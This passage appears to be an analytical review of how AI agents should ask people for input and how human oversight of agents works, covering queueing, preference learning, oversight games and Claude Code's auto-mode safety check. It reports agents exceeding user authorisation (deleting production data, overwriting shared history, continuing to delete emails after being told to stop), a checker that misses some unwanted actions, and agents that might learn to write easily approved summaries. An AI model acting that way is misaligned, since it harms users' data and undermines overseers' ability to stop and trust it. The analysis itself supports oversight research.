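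Their summary says that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in the coding results, even information that arrived 90% of the way through raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points. Success on those tasks also declined much more gradually as the information came later. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so differences of several points may be noise. For example, agents that got the input information after 10% of the work did better than agents that had it all along.

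The other results are less informative. On the tool tasks, agents succeeded 12% of the time with or without constraints. Too few tasks had missing context to support conclusions. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

Late information also wastes work. On the coding tasks, the agents took an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions before a message that came 10% of the way through, and 10.4 before one that came at 90%. This may overstate the waste, because the researchers counted as unnecessary every action a fully informed agent hadn't taken, including useful exploration.

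In a separate test of 300 office sessions, agents could ask for the information themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the tool tasks, a question about the goal would usually have come too late from these models, though newer ones may have better timing.

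An agent should therefore check the goal with the person within its first few actions. The person has probably just written the request and still has it in mind, so the question may also take less effort to answer then. The agent can ask about data after it has looked for the answer itself, but preferably no later than the middle of the task.

### Choosing comparisons for training

A developer who trains a model on human judgements usually has far more pairs of outputs than raters can compare. The developer often uses the comparisons to train a reward model to predict which output people would prefer. Active selection means choosing the next pair for the raters based on what the reward model has already learned.

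Many methods choose the pair whose difference in quality is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that a large uncertainty may not affect which output wins. Suppose the reward model estimates that one output is better than another by 3 points, give or take 2. The first output wins anywhere in that range, so a label would add little. If the estimate for another pair is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either output could be better. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of:

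margin of error − |estimated difference|

This is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove that their method can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In their example, a reward model has to learn d separate things. All but one are clear, with a difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. A standard method spreads its labels evenly, so the number it needs grows roughly as d/ε². Their method concentrates labels on the hard case, so the number grows roughly as d + 1/ε². With d at 100 and ε at 0.1, those expressions come to 10,000 and 200. If all 100 things were equally clear, spreading the labels evenly would already be about right, and their method would save few labels.

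Choosing close pairs can be consistent with the advice to ask easy questions, because a pair can look close for two reasons. If the reward model has too little data so far, raters may find the choice easy, and one or two labels will settle it. If the outputs are almost equally good, the algorithm may use many labels on a difference that hardly matters, as with the 225 questions about two similar flights. Zhao and Jun accept this because their goal is to predict the winner of every pair correctly. A developer who cares more about avoiding large mistakes should stop sooner on pairs that are almost equal.

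Zhao and Jun report that their algorithms beat existing ones on real preference data, but their proof compares two active methods and doesn't show the reduction in questions relative to random choice. *Beyond Labels* compared active selection with random choice for word sentiment. Active selection reduced the number of labels needed for 75% accuracy from more than 2,000 to about 1,300, and the number of four-word rankings from 315 to 196. These reductions of roughly 35% to 40% are much smaller than the tenfold reduction that Google DeepMind researchers achieved in training a language model. The DeepMind researchers compared whole training methods, though, so the choice of pairs may explain only part of their result.

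Selecting which pairs to show raters will probably save them the most work when a few hard distinctions lie among many easy or repetitive ones. It may save little when the pairs are all about equally informative, and Fukuda and Inoue's simulation shows that it can do worse than choosing pairs at random if it ignores how people respond. A developer can check whether selection helps by also having raters label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs. If a reward model trained on those does about as well as one trained on the same number of selected pairs, selection isn't saving the raters any work.

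## What changes when many agents share one person?

A developer who runs ten coding agents may get a sensible question from every one of them and still be unable to keep up. Suppose each agent asks a question after 20 minutes of work, on average, and each answer takes the developer two minutes. If the agents keep working while they wait, each one asks three questions an hour and takes up six minutes of the developer's time, or 10%. The *load* is the share of the developer's time that all the questions take together:

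load = agents × questions per hour × minutes per answer / 60

Ten agents make a load of 100%. The trouble starts earlier, though, because questions don't arrive evenly. Two agents may ask in the same minute, and then one has to wait. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, questions arrive at random moments and most answers are short but a few are long. The average wait before the developer turns to a question is then:

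wait = minutes per answer × load / (1 − load)

| Agents | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The ninth agent adds as much work as the second did, but it more than doubles the wait. If every answer took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would grow by the same proportion with each added agent. If the developer also loses a minute to each interruption, they can keep up with at most six agents instead of nine.

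Many agents stop working when they ask a question and wait for the person to answer. This limits the queue, because a waiting agent asks no further questions, but it leaves agents idle. With the same figures, an average of 7.9 out of ten agents are working at a time, and 10.0 out of twenty, so doubling the number of agents gets only about a quarter more work done.

### One operator, several robots

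People who supervise robots ran into this limit long before coding agents existed. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a measure called *fan-out*, which estimates how many robots one operator can run:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. For the coding agents above, fan-out is (20 + 2) / 2 = 11, assuming the agents take turns perfectly. If they ask at random moments, only about 8.4 of the 11 are working on average.

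The same paper cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study of simulated search robots in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The study's researchers expected that number to depend heavily on the task, as the formula implies, so eight is not a general limit on human attention.

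Agents can also wait a long time for help even when a person's average load is low. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), single robots learning four different tasks needed 21 to 45 seconds of an operator's help in runs of 17 to 41 minutes. Ten such robots would take 8.5% to 30.8% of the operator's time, depending on the task. But the paper warns that these averages don't limit how many robots can call for help at once, and nobody ran the ten robots together.

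*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding four robots at the same time. Twenty problems handled one by one could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time, but in groups of four they took at most 25 minutes. However, the robots guided in groups took slightly longer to plan their movements and succeeded less often.

### How many agents do people run?

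Most people still run one agent at a time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed a week of activity in June 2026 on Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, while more than 10% of users had three or more working at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% never ran two agents at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at once.

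Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports a much higher figure for the same month, with over 60% of users running several tasks at once at some point in the day. Johnston's paper is the better guide because it defines its measure as work in separate threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

The heaviest users get far more work out of agents than other users do. According to *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026), the top 1% of OpenAI's staff regularly get through more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. That equals seven or eight agents running for a full working day, though some of the work presumably happens overnight.

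Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly run agents in parallel. Most worked with two to four sessions at once. They had started running several agents to fill the time spent waiting for a single one. But one participant, who ran five or six, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Participants also missed requests for input and lost track of which session was doing what.

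Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as the share of delays caused by waiting for a person, which could mean much less waiting overall.

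Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, takes the study to mean that agents wait more than they work, but points out that the study never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. The objection is fair, because an idle agent costs very little and its waiting matters only if somebody needs the result.

Agents can shorten the queue by asking fewer questions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, says that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions now that an automatic check handles most approvals. If the agents in the first example asked a ninth as often, each would take up about 1% of the developer's time instead of 10%. But the remaining questions would probably be harder and take longer than two minutes each.

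### A model of agents that share one person

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang work out which questions the agents should send and which the person should answer first. Their example is a purchasing manager with a separate agent for each purchase. Each agent lacks one detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The detail may be in the records of old orders, and the manager certainly knows it.

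The model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing detail, such as adding up suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question, which takes none of its own time. The manager is available in any given period with probability a and answers at most one question. Meanwhile the agent can go on working or searching, and if it finds the detail itself, it withdraws the question. A task is complete when the agent has finished the other work and has the detail. A central controller makes all the choices, and tries to keep the total of four costs as low as possible:

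| Cost | Symbol | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | w | Every period in which the task is unfinished |
| Search | c | Every search |
| Notification | κ | Every question an agent sends |
| Answering | η | Every question the manager answers |

The delay cost is higher for more urgent tasks. It makes sense here to split the query cost into notification and answering, because a withdrawn question still interrupts the manager but takes no time to answer.

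Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the detail, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, the second 21%, the third 14% and the sixth only 2%. An agent that has sent its question and has no other work should keep searching while the manager is away, as long as:

chance of success × (η + w / a) > c

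The left side is the expected saving from a search, since a successful search means the manager doesn't have to answer and the task avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time, the agent should stop searching after five failed searches.

When an agent should first send its question depends on the notification cost. If the cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. At a cost of 3, it should ask after one failed search, and at 8, after three failed searches.

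### Busy agents may need to ask sooner

In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can have more reason to bother the manager than an agent with little. Suppose a search costs 0.1 and all the other costs are 1. The manager is available half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the detail, and if they do, one search finds it. The table gives the expected total cost of two plans.

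| | Search first, and ask if that fails | Ask at once, and search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The other work adds 0.5 to the cost of searching first. If the search succeeds, which happens half the time, the agent still has to do the work and finishes a period later. If the search fails, the agent does the work while waiting for the manager, so the work causes no delay.

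If the agent asks at once, its other work adds only 0.25 to the expected delay. When the manager is available, the agent does that work while the manager answers. The work delays the task only if the manager is away and the search then succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. So the agent with other work should ask immediately, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

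This plan depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. In some software, an agent that has asked must stop searching and wait for the answer, although it can continue its other work. Under that restriction, an agent with one period of other work should search first, because that costs 3.60 and asking at once costs 4. Letting the agent keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question lowers the cost to 3.55, although the manager answers more often.

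That saves 1.4% but requires 50% more answers, and the saving disappears if an answer really costs the manager 1.2 instead of 1. A designer who slightly underestimates the cost of answering could therefore make the manager answer more questions without saving anything. Wang, Liu and Wang also tried a wider range of settings, with repeated searches and more work. The option to withdraw lowered the total cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them. They conclude that counting an agent's questions is a poor way to judge how well it uses a person's attention.

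### Which question should the person answer first?

A tempting design is to give each question a score based on its own urgency and on how likely the agent is to find the answer itself. The manager would always answer the question with the highest score. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score is always best, using three tasks:

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the detail |
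|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, and the agents have no other work. A search costs 0.01, and notification and answering cost 0.05 each. The next table shows the lowest possible total cost for each choice of first answer.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
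| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches. That search will probably fail, but delaying B by another period does little harm. Answering A first is only slightly better than answering B first, because A's agent would probably find the detail it needs without help.

Task C can't be finished without the manager, so it matters how soon the manager is free. If the manager answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B still needs an answer in the second period and C has to wait for the third. If the manager answers B first, A's agent searches in the meantime, and C has to wait for the third period only 25% of the time. Answering B first therefore saves 0.325 on average, far more than A's earlier advantage of 0.035. A and B themselves haven't changed, so no score based on each task alone can rank them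 correctly in both cases.

### The price of shared attention

The controller could find the best plan by comparing every possible course of events, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang's approximation instead calculates, for each pair of tasks, the lowest expected cost if the two share one manager, then subtracts what they would cost if each had its own. The difference is the pair's *price of shared attention*.

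In the simplest case, neither agent has other work and neither can find its detail by searching. The manager answers the more urgent question first, and the other task waits an extra 1/a periods. The price is therefore:

smaller delay cost / a

With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a manager who is available half the time, the price is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tasks. Five such tasks, each with a delay cost of 1, make ten pairs with a total price of 20. Ten tasks make 45 pairs with a total price of 90, so doubling the number of agents more than quadruples the total price of congestion.

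The controller estimates the total cost still to come by adding up the cost of each task alone and the costs of all the pairs of tasks. It then picks the actions for the coming period that minimize the immediate cost plus this estimate. Unlike a stopping rule for a single agent, this method also counts the delay to every other task in the queue, so agents search more and ask less when the manager is busy.

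The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack a detail. When searching can no longer help, the method's cost is at most twice the minimum, and in practice it is much closer to the minimum.

### Tests of the method

The main test used 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the lowest possible cost for comparison.

| Method | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case |
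|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Each agent considers only its own task | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |

On average, the pairwise method's cost was 18% lower than asking about the most urgent task first, 31% lower than asking in random order and 29% lower than searching once before asking, but those three rules are crude. Most of the improvement comes from each agent weighing a search against a question, since agents that did this while ignoring each other were already close to the minimum cost. Accounting for shared attention saved only another 1.1% on average, though in a separate simulation that saving grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48.

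In a further test, GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the purchases. Each agent started without knowing the deadline and had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could meet it. A successful search returned the deadline among misleading documents such as old drafts, and a script played the manager. The agents made all 640 choices correctly, so the costs differed only because of when they searched and when they asked the manager.

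| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise prices | Own task only | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Counting the delay to other tasks made a clear difference only in the last row, where the manager's time was scarce and searches were expensive. The average saving was 11.2%, but it varied so much across the ten sets of tasks that the test alone is not enough to establish it. The model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%.

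### What the model leaves out

Several assumptions make these results look better than they would be in an office. The manager's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct. Agents never act on a guess, although real agents mostly do.

The controller uses figures for how often the manager is available and how likely each search is to succeed. Wang, Liu and Wang tested what happens when these figures are wrong. The average cost stayed within 0.74% of the minimum, but in single cases the cost was as much as 10.3% above it. When the controller underestimated the manager's availability, it did worse than agents that ignored each other.

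The model assumes the manager never tires or stops reading, so the hundredth answer is as good as the first. If answers get worse as questions accumulate, each question does harm beyond the delay it causes, and the model's price of shared attention is too low. The model also has the manager answer one question per period, at unpredictable times, while real people often answer several in one sitting.

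The method probably suits clarifying questions better than approval prompts, because an agent may find a delivery deadline in old orders but not permission to make a new payment. If all the waiting questions are approval prompts, searching won't help, and the controller can do little except put the most urgent ones first.

Long and colleagues tested a simpler kind of help on real people. Their tool has a planning screen, a log of what each agent has done and a dashboard that shows which agents need input. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at the busiest moment and reported that keeping track took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong. The dashboard helped them notice a waiting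 agent sooner, but they still had to work out whether its work was correct.

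## Can a system ask rarely and still avoid disasters?

The main objection to having a system ask less often is that it may skip the one question to which the person would have said no. For example, a coding agent can guess correctly what the person wants done with a thousand files and then delete the customer database without asking.

Weighing costs against benefits partly answers this objection. Suppose a command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth $50,000 to the user, who would spot the problem if the agent asked. Asking then saves $5 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs the user $1, even though the answer will nearly always be "go ahead". But if the agent thinks the chance is 1 in a million, it will value the question at 5 cents and won't ask. The agent will therefore ask about a large possible loss only if it recognises the danger, and language models are often overconfident.

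Small risks also add up over a long task. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

### Why rare questions can fail

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether an agent can learn to avoid irreparable mistakes without asking for help forever. At each step, the agent meets a new situation and either acts or queries a *mentor*, a person with a fixed way of acting who shows the agent what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, assuming none has happened yet. Multiplying these chances together gives the chance of getting through the whole task safely. The agent's shortfall is:

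mentor's chance of getting through safely − agent's chance of getting through safely

The agent never observes these chances, and it can't experiment to learn them because a single experiment might cause a catastrophe. It therefore needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. If the agent copies an earlier answer, the added chance of catastrophe is at most L × distance, where L is a constant and the distance measures how different the two situations are.

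Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. If the share of steps on which an algorithm asks falls to zero as the task gets longer, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some cases where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

To see why, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 20,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. With L at 1, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 80,000 on average. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most 5% of the sections. It has to guess in the others and gets about half of them wrong. Together, its wrong actions bring the chance of catastrophe to about 99.7%.

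Asking 10,000 questions instead wouldn't solve the problem in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, a longer task can have many more sections than questions, and the system can still visit each section often enough for the risks to add up.

### When rare questions are enough

The agent fails in that example because the mentor's choices have no pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose way of acting belongs to a learnable class.

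One measure of whether a class is learnable is its VC dimension. For a choice between two actions, this is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of choices. If the mentor approves every purchase below some limit, the VC dimension is only 1, because no limit would make them approve a $200 purchase and reject a $100 one. In the example with 20,000 unrelated sections, it is 20,000 and keeps growing as the task gets longer. The positive result holds if the VC dimension is finite and no small group of situations comes up too often. It also holds for situations in any order if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

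The algorithm has two parts:

1. It asks the mentor at random steps. It keeps a weight for each way the mentor might act, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the answers, and picks its own behaviour according to the weights.
2. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. With T steps and n features describing each situation, the bounds grow or shrink in proportion to:

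shortfall: T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

number of queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T

Both the shortfall and the share of steps with a query therefore approach zero as T grows. With one feature and a million steps, the agent makes roughly 100 mistakes, each adding about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so the shortfall is about 1%. The table gives rough figures for a million steps, leaving out logarithms and constants.

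| Features | Share of steps with a query | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 8 | 67% | 44% |

With eight features, as in the flight experiment, the share of steps with a query would fall to 10% only after about 10^34 steps. These figures are upper limits, so a real agent might ask far less often. But the guarantee is of little use to an assistant that books fifty flights a year.

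*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent by itself can't find out which is which without risking permanently low reward. With a mentor and local generalization, the number of queries and the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

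### What the guarantee requires of people

A big advantage of this method over calculating the value of each question is that the agent only has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, not that an action is dangerous.

But the agent's measure of similarity has to reflect what matters to the person. Deleting a folder called "old" from a laptop looks much like deleting one from a shared server, but the person may feel very differently about the two. If the agent treats them as similar, it won't ask. Plaut and colleagues suggest using existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a method that compares the wording of commands would miss this difference.

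The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. An agent that learned from the paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands would match their record and still be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use the system if no such mentor exists.

The mentor must also answer immediately, and their way of acting must stay fixed and belong to a class the agent knows in advance. These conditions fit rules such as spending limits or "never email clients without checking" much better than they fit changing tastes or long lists of personal exceptions. The agent has to ask separately about each exception that follows no pattern.

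### An agent that chooses when to defer

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent with fixed habits proposes an action at each step and chooses whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses whether to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it. The game covers a whole task, whereas the off-switch game covered a single decision of this kind.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
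|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Action goes ahead | Action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | Action goes ahead | Person can change or stop the action |

The person can't stop an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent asking at the right moments. Overman and Bayati prove that the agent can safely ask less under two conditions. The first is that the game has a shared quantity Φ such that:

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's behaviour

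person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

If the agent benefits from playing instead of asking in some situation, Φ must have risen, because the other part of the agent's value hasn't changed. The person then benefits too, unless the last term in their own value has fallen. The second condition, that the person gets no separate benefit from the questions, rules that out. When both conditions hold, a switch from asking to playing that helps the agent can't harm the person.

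The second condition is easy to doubt because a developer who answers an agent's questions also learns what it is doing, which may help them catch a later mistake. If the agent stops asking, the developer loses that benefit even though the agent is better off.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same score. In one test, both lost 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the agent asked and 0.1 when the person oversaw. Asking and overseeing together lose 0.2 points, so they are worthwhile if they prevent an unsafe action that has more than a 0.4% chance of happening. With a shared score, anything better for the agent is better for the person by definition, so the guarantee follows almost automatically. Building an agent that really has this goal is hard, and so is listing the unsafe actions beforehand. A weaker guarantee is that if the agent's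 value always stays within δ of the person's and the agent gains more than 2δ by playing, the person gains as well.

Overman and Bayati also tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on an exchange without being told what to buy. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8% of the risky points and 2.7% of the safe ones. But the overseer was a second language model, which doesn't get tired or bored. Both models also learned by making mistakes and being penalized for them, so training them this way on real tasks would put customers' money at risk.

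### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the Oversight Game, neither side has private information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the person knows what they value, and only the agent knows how good its proposed action is.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth 430 on average to the operator. If a bracket is broken, the load will probably fall, and the grab is worth −840. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance it is broken. The grab's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would allow it.

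The robot can detect that the bracket is broken, but if the operator treats its question as routine, she will approve anyway. Asking would lower their shared score by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. Giving the robot and the operator the same goal therefore isn't enough to prevent the accident.

The result is different if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has seen a problem. She can then infer from the question that the grab is dangerous, and she stops it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that this operator minds accidents more than delays, so asking about a broken bracket is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. Asking would be worthwhile even if that chance were as low as 12%.

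This is a reason to ask rarely, apart from saving time. With Tong's payoffs, the operator should stop a grab if its chance of being dangerous is above 34%. Suppose 1 grab in 100 is dangerous, and the robot asks about all of those and some of the safe ones. A bare "Shall I go ahead?" should then make her stop the grab only if the robot asks about fewer than 2% of the safe ones. If it asks more often than that, the chance of danger when it asks is too low to justify stopping. A robot that can explain itself can solve this more easily by mentioning the broken bracket.

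Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn that the robot's grabs are dangerous by watching loads fall, but only after accidents have happened. Tong shows that it can be better for the robot to ask every time it sees the problem, even if the operator ignores the first question, because she will take later ones more seriously.

### Replacing prompts with an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode is meant to make questions rare by having another model answer most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls it a middle path between frequent approvals and skipping permission checks altogether. In August 2026, the company made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans.

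Anthropic describes three ways an action can go through. Actions that only read or search files go ahead at once, as do any that match a narrow rule the user has set. Edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually review and undo later, also go ahead at once. A checking model reviews everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged.

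The check flags actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's environment, and determines whether the user authorised them. If the user says "clean up old branches", for example, the check should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The check is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

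When the check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where no user can respond, it stops.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

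| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The second stage makes the check much less annoying but also less safe. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 unwanted ones, the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through about one more unwanted action. That trade is worth making if the unwanted action would overwrite a scratch file, but not if it would wipe a production database.

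In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. This is the same kind of mistake an assistant makes when it guesses what its user wants. The fallback to manual approval won't catch it, because it alerts the user to actions the check repeatedly blocks, not to a dangerous action the check approves.

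In real use, harm seems less common with auto mode than with manual approval. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database.

That comparison supports the check only weakly. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm is overall. The company that did the analysis also sells the product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

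### One yes for everything

Many Claude Code users avoid prompts by writing rules that act as standing permissions, which apply one answer to every later question of the same kind. A narrow permission, such as letting the agent run a code formatter, does little harm. But a user who permits every Python command has approved any program the agent might write in Python, including one that deletes files.

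Most users who write such rules write broad ones. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command by June 2026, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises companies never to grant unlimited permission for a whole type of operation, because this removes human oversight of every operation of that type. It recommends tying each permission to a particular command or resource, and asking people to reconfirm the riskier ones from time to time.

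Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions while it is on, so that the commands they allow still go through the check. The permissions apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who returns to manual approval for a delicate change may therefore find that Python commands run without a prompt or a check, because of a rule they wrote months earlier.

An agent's good record is another common reason to relax approval requirements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends requiring human decisions where the risk is high or the action is hard to reverse, and loosening these requirements as agents prove reliable.

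This makes sense for common, minor mistakes, but a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent has taken n similar actions without a disaster, the chance of one per action could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. The agent needs about 30,000 clean actions to show that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 would justify a $1 question. Edits to ordinary files don't count towards the total for database deletions, and few agents will delete enough databases to show that they can safely do it without asking.

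### Watching instead of approving

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* presented data from millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to The Greek Courier's reprint of the report (2026).

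Anthropic sees this as people changing strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. That could well be a better use of their attention, since most steps are harmless and somebody who has used an agent for months has probably learned where it goes wrong. Interrupting also lets them explain what they want, which answering "no" to a prompt doesn't.

The numbers don't show that oversight has improved, though. An agent that needs no approvals can do more in a single turn. If a new user's turn contained 5 actions and an experienced user's contained 15, the experienced user would interrupt less often per action (0.6 times per 100 actions, compared with 1). People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up, and they may set harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder interprets the figures to mean that experienced users give the agent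 more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures also don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

Watching also works only if the person can step in before the damage is done. A deletion can take less than a second. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a Meta researcher whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she shut down the process.

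Huang's main objection applies to approving as well as watching. People authorise a whole task, but software grants permission for single operations, and the harm comes from the full sequence. A person might approve 47 steps that each look reasonable without seeing where they lead. Auto mode's check uses the earlier actions in the session as context, but it still decides on one action at a time. A person is more likely to notice the problem if they review the plan before work starts and then review all the changes together before they go live.

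### Making approval harder on purpose

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people get worse at overseeing work as they hand over more of it. People lose practice when they stop doing the work, and they lose track of what is happening if they only watch. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because people have to take over in the rare, difficult cases for which they are least prepared. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals from people who have stopped reading, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

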